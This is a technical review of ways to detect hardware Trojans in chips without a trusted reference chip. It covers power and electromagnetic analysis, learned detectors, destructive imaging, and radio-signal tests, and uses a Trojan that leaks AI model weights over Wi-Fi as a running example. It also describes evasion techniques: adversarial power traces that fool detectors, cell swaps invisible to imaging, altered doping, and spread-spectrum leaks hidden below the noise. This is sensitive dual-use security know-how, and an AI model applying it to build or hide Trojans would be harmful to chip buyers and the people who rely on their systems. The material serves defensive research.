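A buyer can rarely get a golden chip, because proving that a chip is clean takes a laboratory and a trusted layout, and most buyers have no layout. Buying more units doesn't help if they all came from the same infected masks. Without a golden chip, a tester has to compare power or electromagnetic measurements with a simulation of the clean design, with measurements from a large group of untrusted chips, or with other measurements from the suspect chip itself.

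### A simulated reference

A tester with trusted design files can calculate what a clean chip should emit. Software simulates the netlist to find which gates switch on each clock tick, estimates the current each gate draws, and adds up the currents. Tahghigh and Salmani describe a 2017 method by He and colleagues that compares a chip's measured frequency spectrum with one simulated from trusted source code. The researchers tested it on Trojans they had already activated, so the results are little evidence that it detects dormant ones.

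Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026), in *PATCH-FFT*, describe a related method that uses leakage current. In simplified form, the chip's total leakage under input pattern *j* is

*I*ⱼ = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ*ℓ*ᵢⱼ + *r*ⱼ

where *ℓ*ᵢⱼ is the leakage that the design files predict for gate *i*, *s*ᵢ corrects for process variation in that gate, and *r*ⱼ is current that the known gates can't explain. The tester measures many patterns and solves for the corrections. If some current always remains unexplained, the chip may contain extra gates. The method was accurate in simulation, but with realistic process variation, small measurement errors can produce large errors in the solution.

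Neither method works if the design files already contain the Trojan. A designer with clean files and scan access can use the bit-for-bit preamble check, which is more precise. A simulated reference is therefore most useful to an outside laboratory whose client supplies the netlist but can't provide access to the test interface.

### Looking for the odd chip out

Without design files, a tester can measure many chips of the same model and look for any that differ from the rest. This works only if some of the chips are clean. A foundry's cheapest attack is to infect every chip, which requires no second mask, and an outlier search can't detect that. The search is better suited to catching a seller who mixes infected chips with genuine ones.

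Even then, the Trojan's effect has to stand out from process variation. If half the chips are infected and both halves vary equally, a histogram of the measurements shows two peaks only when the averages differ by more than two standard deviations. For example, suppose the Wi-Fi Trojan raises the power ratio between the two parts of the preamble by 1%, and that ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5% across clean chips. The averages then differ by exactly two standard deviations, so the histogram would still have a single broad peak. If two groups appear, the tester can't tell from the measurements which one is clean, but a laboratory could find out by taking apart just a few chips from each.

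In *Method taking into account process dispersion to detect hardware Trojan Horse*, Ngo, Najm and colleagues (2016) measured the electromagnetic field of an encryption circuit on ten FPGAs and calculated a detection probability above 99% for Trojans larger than 1% of the circuit. On a chip that also contains an accelerator, the Wi-Fi Trojan would probably make up well under 1% of the circuit.

### One chip's signal at several time scales

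In January 2026, Tahghigh and Salmani proposed a test for always-on Trojans that needs neither design files nor other chips. They reason that a clean circuit moves through different phases of work, so its emissions should look different at different time scales. An always-on Trojan adds a constant background signal that should look much the same at every time scale.

They tested this on a circuit that performs AES-128, a standard encryption method with a 128-bit key. They used a 1.5-millimetre electromagnetic probe to collect 500 traces from the circuit with and without a Trojan that leaks the key. The analysis has four steps.

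1. Software cuts each trace into short windows and calculates the strength of each frequency in each window. The result is a spectrogram, a map of signal strength over time and frequency. The software repeats this with several window lengths. At 500 million samples per second, for example, a 200-sample window lasts 0.4 microseconds and separates frequencies about 2.5 megahertz apart. Doubling the window halves that spacing but blurs events over twice the time.
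2. The software combines the spectrograms from repeated encryptions into a stability map. At each time and frequency, it divides the average strength by the variance, so a signal that repeats reliably gets a high score.
3. For each time window, the software plots stability against frequency and fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the points as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters called components.
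4. The software takes the median number of components for each window length, and the tester looks at how that number changes as the windows get longer.

More components always fit the points better, so the software needs a rule for when to stop adding them. It chooses the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = *p* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

where *n* is the number of points, *p* is the number of values the model has to estimate, and *L* measures how well the model fits. A component that can take any elliptical shape adds six values: two for its position, three for its shape and one for its weight. It therefore has to raise ln *L* by more than 3 ln *n*. A 200-sample window gives 101 frequencies, so the required improvement is about 14.

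The median number of components for the clean circuit was higher with windows of 120 to 200 samples and fell as the windows got longer. The median for the infected circuit stayed lower throughout and settled at about three for windows of 200 to 400 samples.

Tahghigh and Salmani set no fixed threshold for how much the number should vary. They recognised the infected circuit by comparing its curve with the clean circuit's, which a buyer with one suspect chip can't do. They also used the same key and plaintext in every recording. The Trojan spreads the key over a pseudo-random sequence that depends on the plaintext, so it emitted the same sequence each time. With changing data, its signal would probably be less regular.

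### The follow-up papers

*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, February 2026) tries to detect Trojans with triggers by looking for a difference between electromagnetic traces recorded while the Trojan is active and while it is dormant. The software turns each trace into an image of energy over time and frequency. A neural network trained on photographs reduces each image to 512 numbers, and further statistical steps reduce those to one. A mixture model then checks whether the 1,000 traces form one group or two.

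This version does have thresholds, and flags a chip if two groups fit the data clearly better than one and the smaller group holds at least 20% of the traces. It flagged all four Trojans tested and passed the clean circuit. But according to the paper, triggered Trojans are likely to be active in only 2% to 5% of traces, so the rule would pass chips that contain them.

One of the four results also depended on a sorting error. The Trojan was active in 10.6% of the 1,000 encryptions, but the model assigned 21.15% of the traces to the unusual group. If it had sorted them correctly, the chip would have passed. An always-on Trojan would probably pass too, because there would be no traces with the Trojan dormant to compare against.

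In March, Tahghigh and Salmani returned to always-on Trojans in *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026). They added a second Trojan, a 101-gate ring oscillator, and limited the mixture model to ten components. They also added measures of how often the software chose all ten components and how much the chosen number varied between runs. For the key-leaking Trojan, the number stayed near the maximum at every window length and varied little, whereas for the clean circuit it seldom reached the maximum and varied more.

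That reverses part of the January result, in which a Trojan of the same design produced fewer components than the clean circuit. Another problem is that the ring oscillator's median fell gradually as the windows got longer, as the clean circuit's had in January. Tahghigh and Salmani now say that the number of components isn't enough on its own, and they also rely on the other two measures.

Those two measures overlap, however, because a number that is nearly always at its maximum can't vary much. If 95% of runs give ten components and the rest give eight, the variance is only 0.19. Tahghigh and Salmani found the same general pattern with maximums of eight and twelve, so the choice of ten doesn't explain the result. They give no threshold or false-alarm rate, and with only one clean circuit they can't measure how much clean circuits differ from each other.

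### Detectors that learn from power traces

Three other 2026 studies trained software to detect tampering from power traces: *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, Senevirathne and Rezaei's PATCH-FFT, and *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* by Thummala, Winton and colleagues. All three needed traces from clean hardware, and the first two also needed labelled traces from infected hardware.

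| Study | Training data | Hardware | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans* | Clean traces, then clean and infected ones to set the threshold | Encryption and serial-port circuits on FPGAs | 55.7% to 92.2% accuracy on simulated dormant Trojans |
| Senevirathne and Rezaei | Clean and infected traces, with a separate model for each Trojan | Encryption circuits on FPGAs | 89.56% accuracy on dormant Trojans, 92.31% on active ones |
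| Thummala and colleagues | Clean traces only | One microcontroller with altered firmware | 93.2% of tampered traces caught, with 1% false alarms |

The method in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans* predicts each power sample from the 50 before it. It draws a smooth curve *X* through those samples and updates an internal state *h* along the curve:

*h*(*t*) = *h*(*t*₀) + ∫ *f*(*h*(*s*)) d*X*(*s*)

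A neural network learns *f* from clean traces, so its predictions should be worse on an infected chip. The software flags a trace if the average squared error exceeds a threshold. To imitate dormant Trojans, the researchers added random noise to clean traces. Accuracy was 55.7%, close to guessing, when the noise was 1% of the trace's peak, 80.2% at 3%, and 92.2% at 5%. So the method can detect added noise, but a worse oscilloscope would also add noise.

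PATCH-FFT converts each trace of 2,500 samples into the strengths of 1,251 frequencies and divides them into 79 groups. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then looks for patterns within and between groups. Unlike the noise experiment, the PATCH-FFT experiment used recordings of real dormant Trojans. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% for a Trojan that leaks the key through small changes in leakage current to 100% for one with a code generator that runs constantly. The paper doesn't report false alarms and misses separately.

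Both studies used the same public dataset, with about 10,000 traces for each state of each circuit. Senevirathne and Rezaei state that each circuit's traces came from a single FPGA, while according to the other paper, which they also co-wrote, the dataset used two boards. To imitate process variation, PATCH-FFT's test rescaled each trace and added filtered noise. Accuracy on dormant Trojans fell to 84.1% at 15% variation. Nearly all of the drop came from the noise, because the software normalises every trace and so cancels almost all of the rescaling. Real chips can also differ in the shape of their spectra, a difference that normalisation doesn't remove.

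Thummala and colleagues use a generative adversarial network to avoid training on infected data. One neural network produces imitation power traces, and a second learns to tell them from real clean ones and then scores new traces. The researchers say the method needs no trusted reference hardware, but their procedure starts by recording a population of authenticated clean devices. They tested it on one microcontroller in one session, and they changed its firmware instead of its circuitry.

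The results for individual changes are puzzling. One added routine runs only when the first byte of the plaintext has a particular value. With random plaintexts, that would happen in about 4 of 1,000 traces, yet the detector flagged all 1,000. Either the plaintexts weren't random or the detector responded to something else, such as a shift in the program's timing. Another change added a hidden command that the test never ran. The detector flagged none of its 1,000 traces, even at a threshold that flags 5% of clean ones. If those traces looked like clean ones, it should have flagged about 50. Something other than the hidden command may have changed between recordings, or the table may contain an error.

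### Trojans that mislead the detector

An attacker can also design a Trojan to evade a learned detector. In *Evasive Hardware Trojan through Adversarial Power Trace*, Omidi, Khasawneh and Alouani (2024) added a small circuit whose power draw disguises an active Trojan. Before the change, the detector caught 92% to 100% of traces from each of six Trojans. Afterwards it caught almost none, both in circuit simulations and on an FPGA.

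Filtering out frequencies that the original circuit doesn't normally produce restored full detection for two of the six Trojans. For another two, detection recovered only to 48% and 33%, and the team found no useful filter for the last two. An attacker who knew about a filter could get past it, but the disguise then needed 6 to 35 times as much power, which might make it easier to find in other ways. Training the detector on disguised traces helped against weak disguises, but it helped less against strong ones and made the detector less accurate on ordinary traces.

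Keeping the detector's internal settings secret isn't enough protection, because the attack works even when the attacker has only an imitation of the detector. A buyer who chooses a new workload and probe position after the chip is made would probably be harder to fool. Tahghigh and Salmani didn't test whether a similar disguise could restore the variation they expect from a clean chip.

### From an encryption circuit to an accelerator with a radio

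Most of these experiments used a small encryption circuit on an FPGA, often with the same board for the clean and infected versions. Using the same board leaves out process variation. Adding a Trojan may also cause the design software to move the rest of the circuit, and unless the researchers lock the original circuit in place, the detector may learn to recognise the new arrangement instead of the Trojan.

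Accelerators and radios also behave differently from an encryption circuit. An accelerator repeats a fixed schedule, and a radio contains oscillators that may run continuously in normal operation. A test that treats a persistent signal as suspicious could therefore flag a clean chip. The Wi-Fi Trojan is always on, but it alters only about 2.5% of each full frame cycle, so it may not produce the constant background signal that Tahghigh and Salmani look for.

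A convincing experiment would use manufactured chips that contain both an accelerator and a radio. The researchers would fix the detection threshold in advance, then test new chips without knowing which were infected. About 300 clean chips with no false alarms would show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. The infected chips should include unfamiliar Trojans and some designed to evade the detector.

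For the Wi-Fi Trojan, a tester may do better to compare the chip with itself under different weights. The tester fills the weight memory with copies of one byte, leaves the accelerator idle, and records the baseband's power or emissions at the start of each frame, then repeats this with a different byte. The weights shouldn't affect how a clean chip's baseband produces the preamble, so a consistent difference between the two sets of recordings suggests a Trojan. An infected chip leaks the same byte in every frame, so averaging the recordings makes the effect clearer. Both sets come from the same chip, so variation between chips doesn't matter.

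Suppose the two bytes change the measurement by 0.01% and each recording has 5% random noise. To keep the error rate at 5% in each direction, the tester needs about 5.4 million frames per byte. Recording both sets at 3,105 frames per second takes about an hour.

The tester should try several pairs of bytes and switch often between the two in each pair, so that a slow change in temperature doesn't look like a Trojan. The contents of memory can also slightly change a clean chip's leakage current, so a difference that appears only in the first part of the preamble is much more suspicious than one that appears throughout. None of the studies above included this test, so the 0.01% is only a guess.

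## Imaging the chip and comparing it with its design

A laboratory that opens the chip can look directly for a Trojan's extra circuitry, even if the Trojan is dormant, whereas power and electromagnetic measurements detect only its effects. The most detailed methods destroy the chip, so the laboratory can use them on only a sample of the chips.

### From a package to a stack of images

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. Most of the papers are about recovering a circuit from a finished chip or working out what a recovered circuit does. The usual procedure for a manufactured chip has five steps.

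1. The laboratory dissolves the plastic package in acid or mills off a metal lid. It often cuts through one spare chip first to measure how thick each layer is.
2. An operator removes one layer at a time by etching, polishing or bombarding the surface with ions. The surface has to stay flat, and stopping too late damages the layer below.
3. A scanning electron microscope photographs each exposed layer. One image covers only a small tile, so the microscope takes many overlapping images and software stitches them together.
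4. Software aligns the layers and identifies the transistors, the wires and the vias, which are small vertical connections between layers.
5. If the tester has the layout, software compares the images with it. Otherwise the software traces the connections and tries to reconstruct the netlist.

A tester with the layout can skip much of this work. Most digital logic consists of standard cells, whose transistors all sit in the bottom layer of the chip. The tester can remove the silicon from the back, photograph this layer and check every cell, but won't see the wiring above.

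### Forty planted changes

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) compared images of four chips with their designs, which a member of the team had created. The chips were made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes; smaller numbers mean newer generations with smaller transistors.

The chips were already finished, so a red team altered the design files instead. In four places per chip, the altered file showed a filler cell, which only fills space, where the real chip had a logic cell. In six other places, it showed the wrong type of logic cell. A blue team then had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

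The blue team's software lined up the images with the design file, corrected distortions from the stitching and cut out a picture of each cell. To find added logic, it looked for vias where the file showed filler. To find swapped cells, it compared each picture with a reference picture of the same cell type.

| Process | Cells | Area | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
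|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The comparison took another two to five hours per chip. The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. A person spending a minute on each false alarm could check them all in about nine hours.

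Dirt on the chips affected 161 cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. It suggests working in a clean room with a microscope designed for chips. Steffen Becker, a member of the team, told the trade fair COMPAMED that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars.

The test at 28 nanometres included only six swapped cells, so its result is consistent with missing anywhere from 12% to 88% of such swaps. The red team also chose the positions of the swaps at random, whereas an attacker could choose cells that are hard to tell apart.

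### Cells that look the same

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images to find out whether sharper ones would have prevented the misses. They combined up to 50 pictures of each cell type into a map of its vias. They then compared every pair of types that have the same width but different logic, using the score

*S* = *m*/(*m* + *u*)

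where *m* is the number of via positions that match and *u* is the number of vias without a match. Two cells with 12 matches and 4 unmatched vias score 0.75. If two cells score 1, no picture of their vias can tell them apart, however sharp it is.

The 28-nanometre cell library had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, although its closest pair scored 0.97. Most of the closest pairs at 28 nanometres consisted of a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. Better microscopes would therefore reduce the false alarms and prevent some, but not all, of the misses.

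Comparing via positions found all 24 swapped cells from the original experiment, including the three the blue team missed. False alarms for swapped cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre one, where the software misidentified bright spots as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods.

They also designed a Trojan for a small open-source processor. In the 28-nanometre layout, they swapped two buffers and inverters so that the processor treats all software as fully privileged. No wire had to move, and images like those in the experiment would not reveal the change. They expect it to be hard to detect with many functional tests too, which may be too pessimistic. An inverter in place of a buffer flips its signal every time, so a pattern that tests that wire for a stuck-at fault would normally catch a single swap.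 But several swaps can mask each other, and a dishonest foundry may be running the tests.

The designer can prevent the problem by setting the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. In the 28-nanometre processor, this increased area by only 0.013% and power by only 0.022%.

### Altered doping

A foundry can also change a transistor without changing its shape. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements to silicon, a step called doping, to control how it conducts. Altered doping can change what a gate does while every wire and via still matches the layout, so ordinary electron microscope images may look normal.

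Some microscope settings reveal doping. Dorschel and colleagues cite work from 2014 that used them to detect circuits whose doping had been altered, but they expect it to be difficult and expensive to get uniformly good images of doping across a whole chip.

DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) describe a related check in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*. After thinning the silicon to less than 5 micrometres, they use voltage contrast, in which differences in electrical charge make some areas of the image brighter. This shows the wells, the doped regions that contain each type of transistor. The check might miss a Trojan that alters regions much smaller than a well. It also has to be done before the next step, which etches the transistors away.

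### Newer and larger chips

DiBattista and colleagues have shown that specialist laboratories can take apart 10-nanometre chips layer by layer. Published research on recovering whole circuits is less advanced. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on chips at 22 nanometres or below and concluded that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes. Their conclusion may underestimate private and government laboratories, which don't publish everything they can do.

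Large chips take a long time to image, even if they were made with older processes. The blue team's microscope took 36 hours to photograph 0.96 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip. At that speed, a small chip of 25 square millimetres would take 39 days, and a large data-centre accelerator of about 800 square millimetres would take 3.4 years. Several microscopes could share the work, but newer chips have smaller features, so the same area needs more pixels.

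The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists imaging times from about two minutes to nearly 31 days, depending on the settings, for a 130-nanometre chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 millimetres. A tester can therefore scan the whole chip coarsely and use the slower settings only on suspicious areas, although the coarse scan could miss a single altered cell.

### Infrared, X-rays and magnetic fields

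Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can photograph the circuitry through the back of the chip without damaging it. The smallest distance it can resolve is roughly

*d* = *λ*/(2NA)

where *λ* is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air, NA can't exceed 1, so light with a wavelength of 1.1 micrometres resolves 0.55 micrometres at best. An average cell on the 28-nanometre chip was only about 0.8 micrometres across. Infrared can therefore show large blocks, such as an unexpected memory, but not the vias that distinguish one cell from another. Dorschel and colleagues mention proposals to build optical markers into the cells, which would make them easier to identify under infrared light.

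X-rays can show finer detail and pass through all the layers. Commercial laboratory machines typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). The paper describes an instrument that can image 160-nanometre features. With an earlier detector, the same instrument took about 240 hours to image the same region. Even 160 nanometres is too coarse to resolve individual vias on a modern chip.

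A synchrotron, a large ring in which fast electrons produce very bright X-rays, can do much better. In ptychography, the beam scans overlapping spots on the sample, and a computer reconstructs an image from the pattern of scattered X-rays at each spot. Holler and colleagues used it to image a 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. Such scans use several hundred beam positions at each of a few thousand angles, so the computer may have to combine about a million patterns. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports using a neural network to make the reconstruction up to 9.57 times faster.

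The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes imaging a commercial chip, made with a 7-nanometre process, at a resolution of 4 nanometres. Data collection took 40 hours, but Fattaruso writes in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* that it could in theory take one hour.

But the volume was tiny. The instrument measured about 14,000 resolution elements per second, so if each is a 4-nanometre cube, 40 hours covers about 130 cubic micrometres. At that rate, scanning one square millimetre of a chip to a depth of 5 micrometres would take about 177 years, or more than four years at the theoretical speed. Imaging at this resolution also usually destroys the chip, because researchers cut out a small pillar so that the beam can pass through it from all sides.

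Magnetic imaging is much faster but far less detailed. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022), Ashok, Turner and colleagues placed a thin diamond on an opened FPGA. Defects in the diamond glow red under a green laser, and their response to microwaves depends on the local magnetic field. A camera can therefore map the fields that currents in the chip produce. Each image covered about 4 by 4 millimetres, with pixels 6 micrometres wide, and took one to five minutes.

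Neural networks then grouped the images without labels showing which came from infected configurations. The smallest Trojans they could detect had triggers making up 0.5% of the circuit's logic. One pixel covers about 55 cells at the density of the 28-nanometre chip, so the method can't identify a single altered cell. It also needs current to flow, so it is closer to a power measurement than to a photograph of the circuit.

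The table compares the methods. The times for a large accelerator assume one instrument and simply scale up the figures above. The infrared row assumes a 4-megapixel camera taking one picture per second.

| Method | Finest detail | Coverage | Time for 800 mm² | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, one layer | Individual vias | 0.96 mm² in 36 hours | 3.4 years | No |
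| Infrared, in air | 0.55 µm at best | About 0.3 mm² per picture | About 40 minutes | Yes |
| Synchrotron X-rays | 4 nm | About 130 µm³ in 40 hours | About 140,000 years | Usually not |
| Quantum diamond microscope | About 6 µm | 16 mm² in 1 to 5 minutes | 1 to 4 hours | Yes, but with its package opened |

### How many chips to destroy

Taking apart one chip is enough to check a batch only if the foundry infected every chip in it. Ashok and colleagues warn that a foundry may infect only some of the chips if the reward justifies the cost of a second mask, as it might for bank login cards.

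If a fraction *p* of chips are infected, a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for spot-checking an accelerator's answers. If the foundry had infected half the batch, five chips would be enough for a 95% chance. With 1% infected, destroying 10 chips gives a 9.6% chance, and a 95% chance takes 299 chips. At 36 hours each, imaging 299 chips would take one microscope about 15 months, even for chips as small as the 28-nanometre one. If the comparison recognised the Trojan on only half of the infected chips, the tester would need 598.

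The sample has to be random. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining destructive imaging with a "cut-and-choose" protocol, in which the buyer picks some of the delivered chips to destroy and uses the rest. The supplier must not know in advance which ones the buyer will pick. Even then, if all 299 chips destroyed are clean, the buyer can conclude only that probably no more than 1% of the batch is infected, which could be about 100 chips in a batch of 10,000.

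A buyer without the layout can still check whether chips differ from one another. Courbon (2019), in *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis*, describes a cheaper procedure that photographs one full layer and compares standard cells within and between chips. Like any comparison between untrusted chips, it could reveal a Trojan only if some of the chips lack it.

### Finding the path from the weights to the radio

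The Trojan that leaks AI model weights over Wi-Fi requires a larger change to the chip than altered doping or a few swapped cells. The version that Barbaza and colleagues built adds a lookup table and a connection that carries the weights to it. The table holds 256 variants of the preamble's short repeating sequence, one for each possible byte. Each variant consists of 16 I/Q samples of two numbers each, so the table holds 8,192 numbers, or about 98,000 bits at 12 bits per number.

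The FPGA version used no more memory blocks than the clean one, so the design software probably built the table from ordinary logic. On a manufactured chip, the table would appear as an extra memory or a group of extra logic cells. If a dishonest foundry added it, the designer's layout would show neither.

Barbaza and colleagues argue that the Trojan is too small to spot, which is true for a person searching unaided. Looking at each cell on the 28-nanometre chip for one second would take 17 days without a break.

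The argument is much weaker against software that compares every cell with the layout, because the chance of noticing an added cell doesn't depend on how many other cells the chip has. Puschner and colleagues' changes made up only 0.001% of the cells, and their software found all 16 added cells. With so few trials, the miss rate could still be as high as 17%. Even at that rate, the chance of missing all ten cells of a ten-cell addition would be about one in 50 million if misses were independent. A speck of dust could hide several neighbouring cells at once, so the real chance is higher, but checking a second sample would help.

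False alarms are a bigger problem than the Trojan's size. At the blue team's rate for 28-nanometre chips, checking a 25-square-millimetre chip would produce about 9,400. The tester can start with the baseband, where the Trojan has to alter the preamble. If the baseband takes up one square millimetre, photographing its cells would take about a day and a half. Several unexpected cells close together near the preamble block would be much more suspicious than isolated cells scattered across the chip.

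The new connection is harder to see, because images of the bottom layer don't show wires. A long wire usually needs buffers, which would appear as extra cells in those images, but to see the wire, the laboratory has to photograph the metal layers too. If the accelerator and the radio already share a data bus, the attacker may not need a new long wire.

Non-destructive methods are less promising here. Infrared imaging might reveal the table if the attacker built it as a separate memory. A diamond microscope averages its measurements over minutes, and the Trojan alters only a brief part of each frame, so it would change the average current very little.

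A buyer without the layout has to reconstruct the circuit and work out what it does. Analysts start with what Karadağ and colleagues call a "sea of gates", group closely connected gates, and compare the groups with known circuits. Karadağ and colleagues consider error-free recovery unrealistic and say that good results require several samples of the same chip. They could reproduce key results from only seven of the 187 papers.

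The buyer may not need to understand the whole circuit, because the preamble's correct values are public. An analyst could trace the wiring back from the digital-to-analogue converter to the block that produces the preamble, then check whether the weight memory can influence it. This still requires reconstructing the whole path accurately, and one missed via could hide a connection.

A government inspector can do the same analysis without a microscope, using a layout that the manufacturer supplies. If the manufacturer put the Trojan in that layout, the inspector can find the connection there. The inspector then needs the images only to confirm that the chip matches the layout, in case the manufacturer supplied a version with the Trojan removed.

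## Measuring the radio signal in the laboratory

A Trojan that leaks data by radio has to change the transmitted signal, which a tester can record without opening the chip. The recording also captures anything a Trojan in the analogue front end adds, which a check of the baseband's digital samples would miss.

### The standard transmitter tests

Manufacturers already test Wi-Fi transmitters against published limits. The tester usually connects the antenna port to a measuring instrument by cable, so that walls and nearby radios don't affect the result. Four of these measurements matter most for detecting Trojans.

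Output power is the average strength of the signal during a frame. The spectral mask limits how much power the transmitter may emit outside the channel. For example, 30 megahertz from the centre of a 20-megahertz channel, the signal must be at least 40 dB weaker than inside the channel. Testers also measure the receiver's bit error rate.

The fourth measurement, error vector magnitude (EVM), shows how far the transmitted I/Q points lie from their ideal positions:

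EVM = √(Σₖ|*r*ₖ − *s*ₖ|² / Σₖ|*s*ₖ|²)

where *s*ₖ is the ideal point and *r*ₖ the measured one. Engineers often convert this to decibels as 20 log₁₀(EVM). At 54 megabits per second, Wi-Fi allows an EVM of −25 dB, or about 5.6%. Rohde & Schwarz's *IEEE 802.11ax Technology Introduction* also lists spectral flatness, which measures whether the subcarriers are equally strong.

These limits have to be loose enough for clean chips to pass despite process variation, which also leaves room for a Trojan. Each chip has its own normal amplitude and frequency within the permitted range. In *Hardware Dithering*, Kapatsori, Liu and colleagues describe a Trojan that represents 0 and 1 by switching the chip between this normal state and a slightly shifted one. The chip passes if both states are within the limits. The attacker can't know in advance what is normal for a particular chip, so the rogue receiver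 relies on the difference between the two states.

Some limits on error vector magnitude (EVM) are loose. At 12 megabits per second, Wi-Fi allows an EVM of −10 dB, or about 32%. Abdelazim and colleagues describe a Trojan that hides data by moving some of the I/Q points in the frame data. It also distorts the signal when it is not leaking data, so that the distortion looks like a permanent defect. The Trojan can raise the EVM by up to 10 dB without breaking the standard. A tester who compares the chip with others of the same model could still notice that its EVM is unusually poor. In *The Pulse-Shaping Trojan*, Dhole, Farahnak-Ghazani and colleagues (2025) use EVM to measure how hard it is to detect another Trojan that alters the filter shaping the transmitted wave.

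Error correction can also hide a leak. Wi-Fi adds redundant bits so that a receiver can correct some errors. In *Demonstrating and Mitigating the Risk of an FEC-Based Hardware Trojan*, Subramani, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2019) studied a Trojan in the circuit that adds these bits. The Trojan replaces some of the legitimate bits with leaked ones, and an ordinary receiver corrects them as if noise had caused the errors. A bit error rate measured after correction can therefore look normal. The tester should also count errors before correction, because there should be almost none on a cable with little noise.

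### Forty chips with an encryption key to leak

*Silicon Demonstration Of Hardware Trojan Design And Detection In Wireless Cryptographic Ics* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence from manufactured chips. Its chip encrypts data with a 128-bit AES key and sends the result through an ultra-wideband transmitter, which uses very short radio pulses. The foundry TSMC made the chip with a 350-nanometre process.

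The team built two Trojans that leak one bit of the key with each encrypted bit, so every 128-bit block carries the whole key. *Security and Trust in the Analog/Mixed-Signal/RF Domain*, by Antonopoulos, Kapatsori and Makris, describes how they work. One Trojan uses a single extra transistor in the power amplifier to raise the output slightly whenever the key bit is 0. The other raises the frequency of the pulses instead. The transmission still follows the protocol, and the legitimate receiver gets the right data.

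The researchers measured the transmitted power over time for 40 clean circuits and 40 with each of two Trojans, then drew an envelope three standard deviations above and below the clean average. Even with the Trojans at the strongest of their 15 settings, all 80 infected circuits stayed inside the envelope. An envelope this wide catches very little. If a Trojan shifted a normally distributed measurement by half a standard deviation, 99.4% of infected chips would still fall inside.

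For the next test, every circuit transmitted the same six blocks of encrypted data, and the researchers recorded the total power. When they plotted these measurements in three dimensions, the clean and infected groups overlapped. The three groups became clearly separate after the researchers applied principal component analysis and a one-class classifier, which learns a boundary around the clean group.

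Antonopoulos and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test. If none of the 40 clean circuits caused a false alarm, that would show only that the rate is probably below about 7%. Liu and colleagues count 40 chips in total, so each chip probably contained all three versions of the circuit. The clean and infected groups would then have had nearly the same process variation. Detection would be harder for a tester comparing golden chips from one batch with suspect chips from another.

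### Why the leak leaves a pattern

The classifier worked because the Trojan has to change the signal in a regular way. In *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic Integrated Circuits*, Makris argues that an attacker can't separate the leaked data from the legitimate signal unless the Trojan gives the leaked data some structure. The defender doesn't know what the structure is, but statistical analysis may still reveal that it exists.

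Suppose two blocks of encrypted data each contain 64 ones. The Trojan adds 2% to the energy of a 1 when the matching key bit is 0, and doesn't change the zeros. If 40 of the ones in the first block line up with zeros in the key, the total energy of that block's ones rises by 1.25%. If only 24 do in the second block, the rise is 0.75%. On a clean chip, the two blocks should be equally strong, however powerful the transmitter is. On the infected chip, the ones in the first block carry about 0.5% more energy than those in the second, so the ratio between the blocks is abnormal even though each block's power looks normal on its own.

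The tester could also examine individual bits. Kapatsori and colleagues put a Trojan in a chip of the same basic design and measured the amplitude and frequency of each of the 128 bits in one transmission. A clean chip should produce two groups of points, one for encrypted zeros and one for encrypted ones. The infected chip produced four because each group split according to the key bit. A simple clustering algorithm recovered both the encrypted data and the key without a mistake. The attacker uses this method to read the leak, but a tester could also use it to discover the leak without a golden chip.

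A tester who controls the key can run an even better test by choosing, for any two keys, inputs that encrypt to the same output. The chip should then transmit the same signal under both keys, and a consistent difference would suggest that the key is affecting the radio. Liu and colleagues' published results don't include this comparison.

### Leaks below the noise

An attacker can make the leak weaker than the noise by spreading each bit over many samples. The Trojan multiplies the bit by a fast code of positive and negative values and adds the result to the legitimate signal at very low power. The rogue receiver has the same code, so it can multiply the samples by those values and add them up. The amplitude of the leaked signal grows in proportion to the number of samples, *N*, while the amplitude of the noise grows only in proportion to √*N*. The SNR is a ratio of powers, so it improves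 by a factor of *N*.

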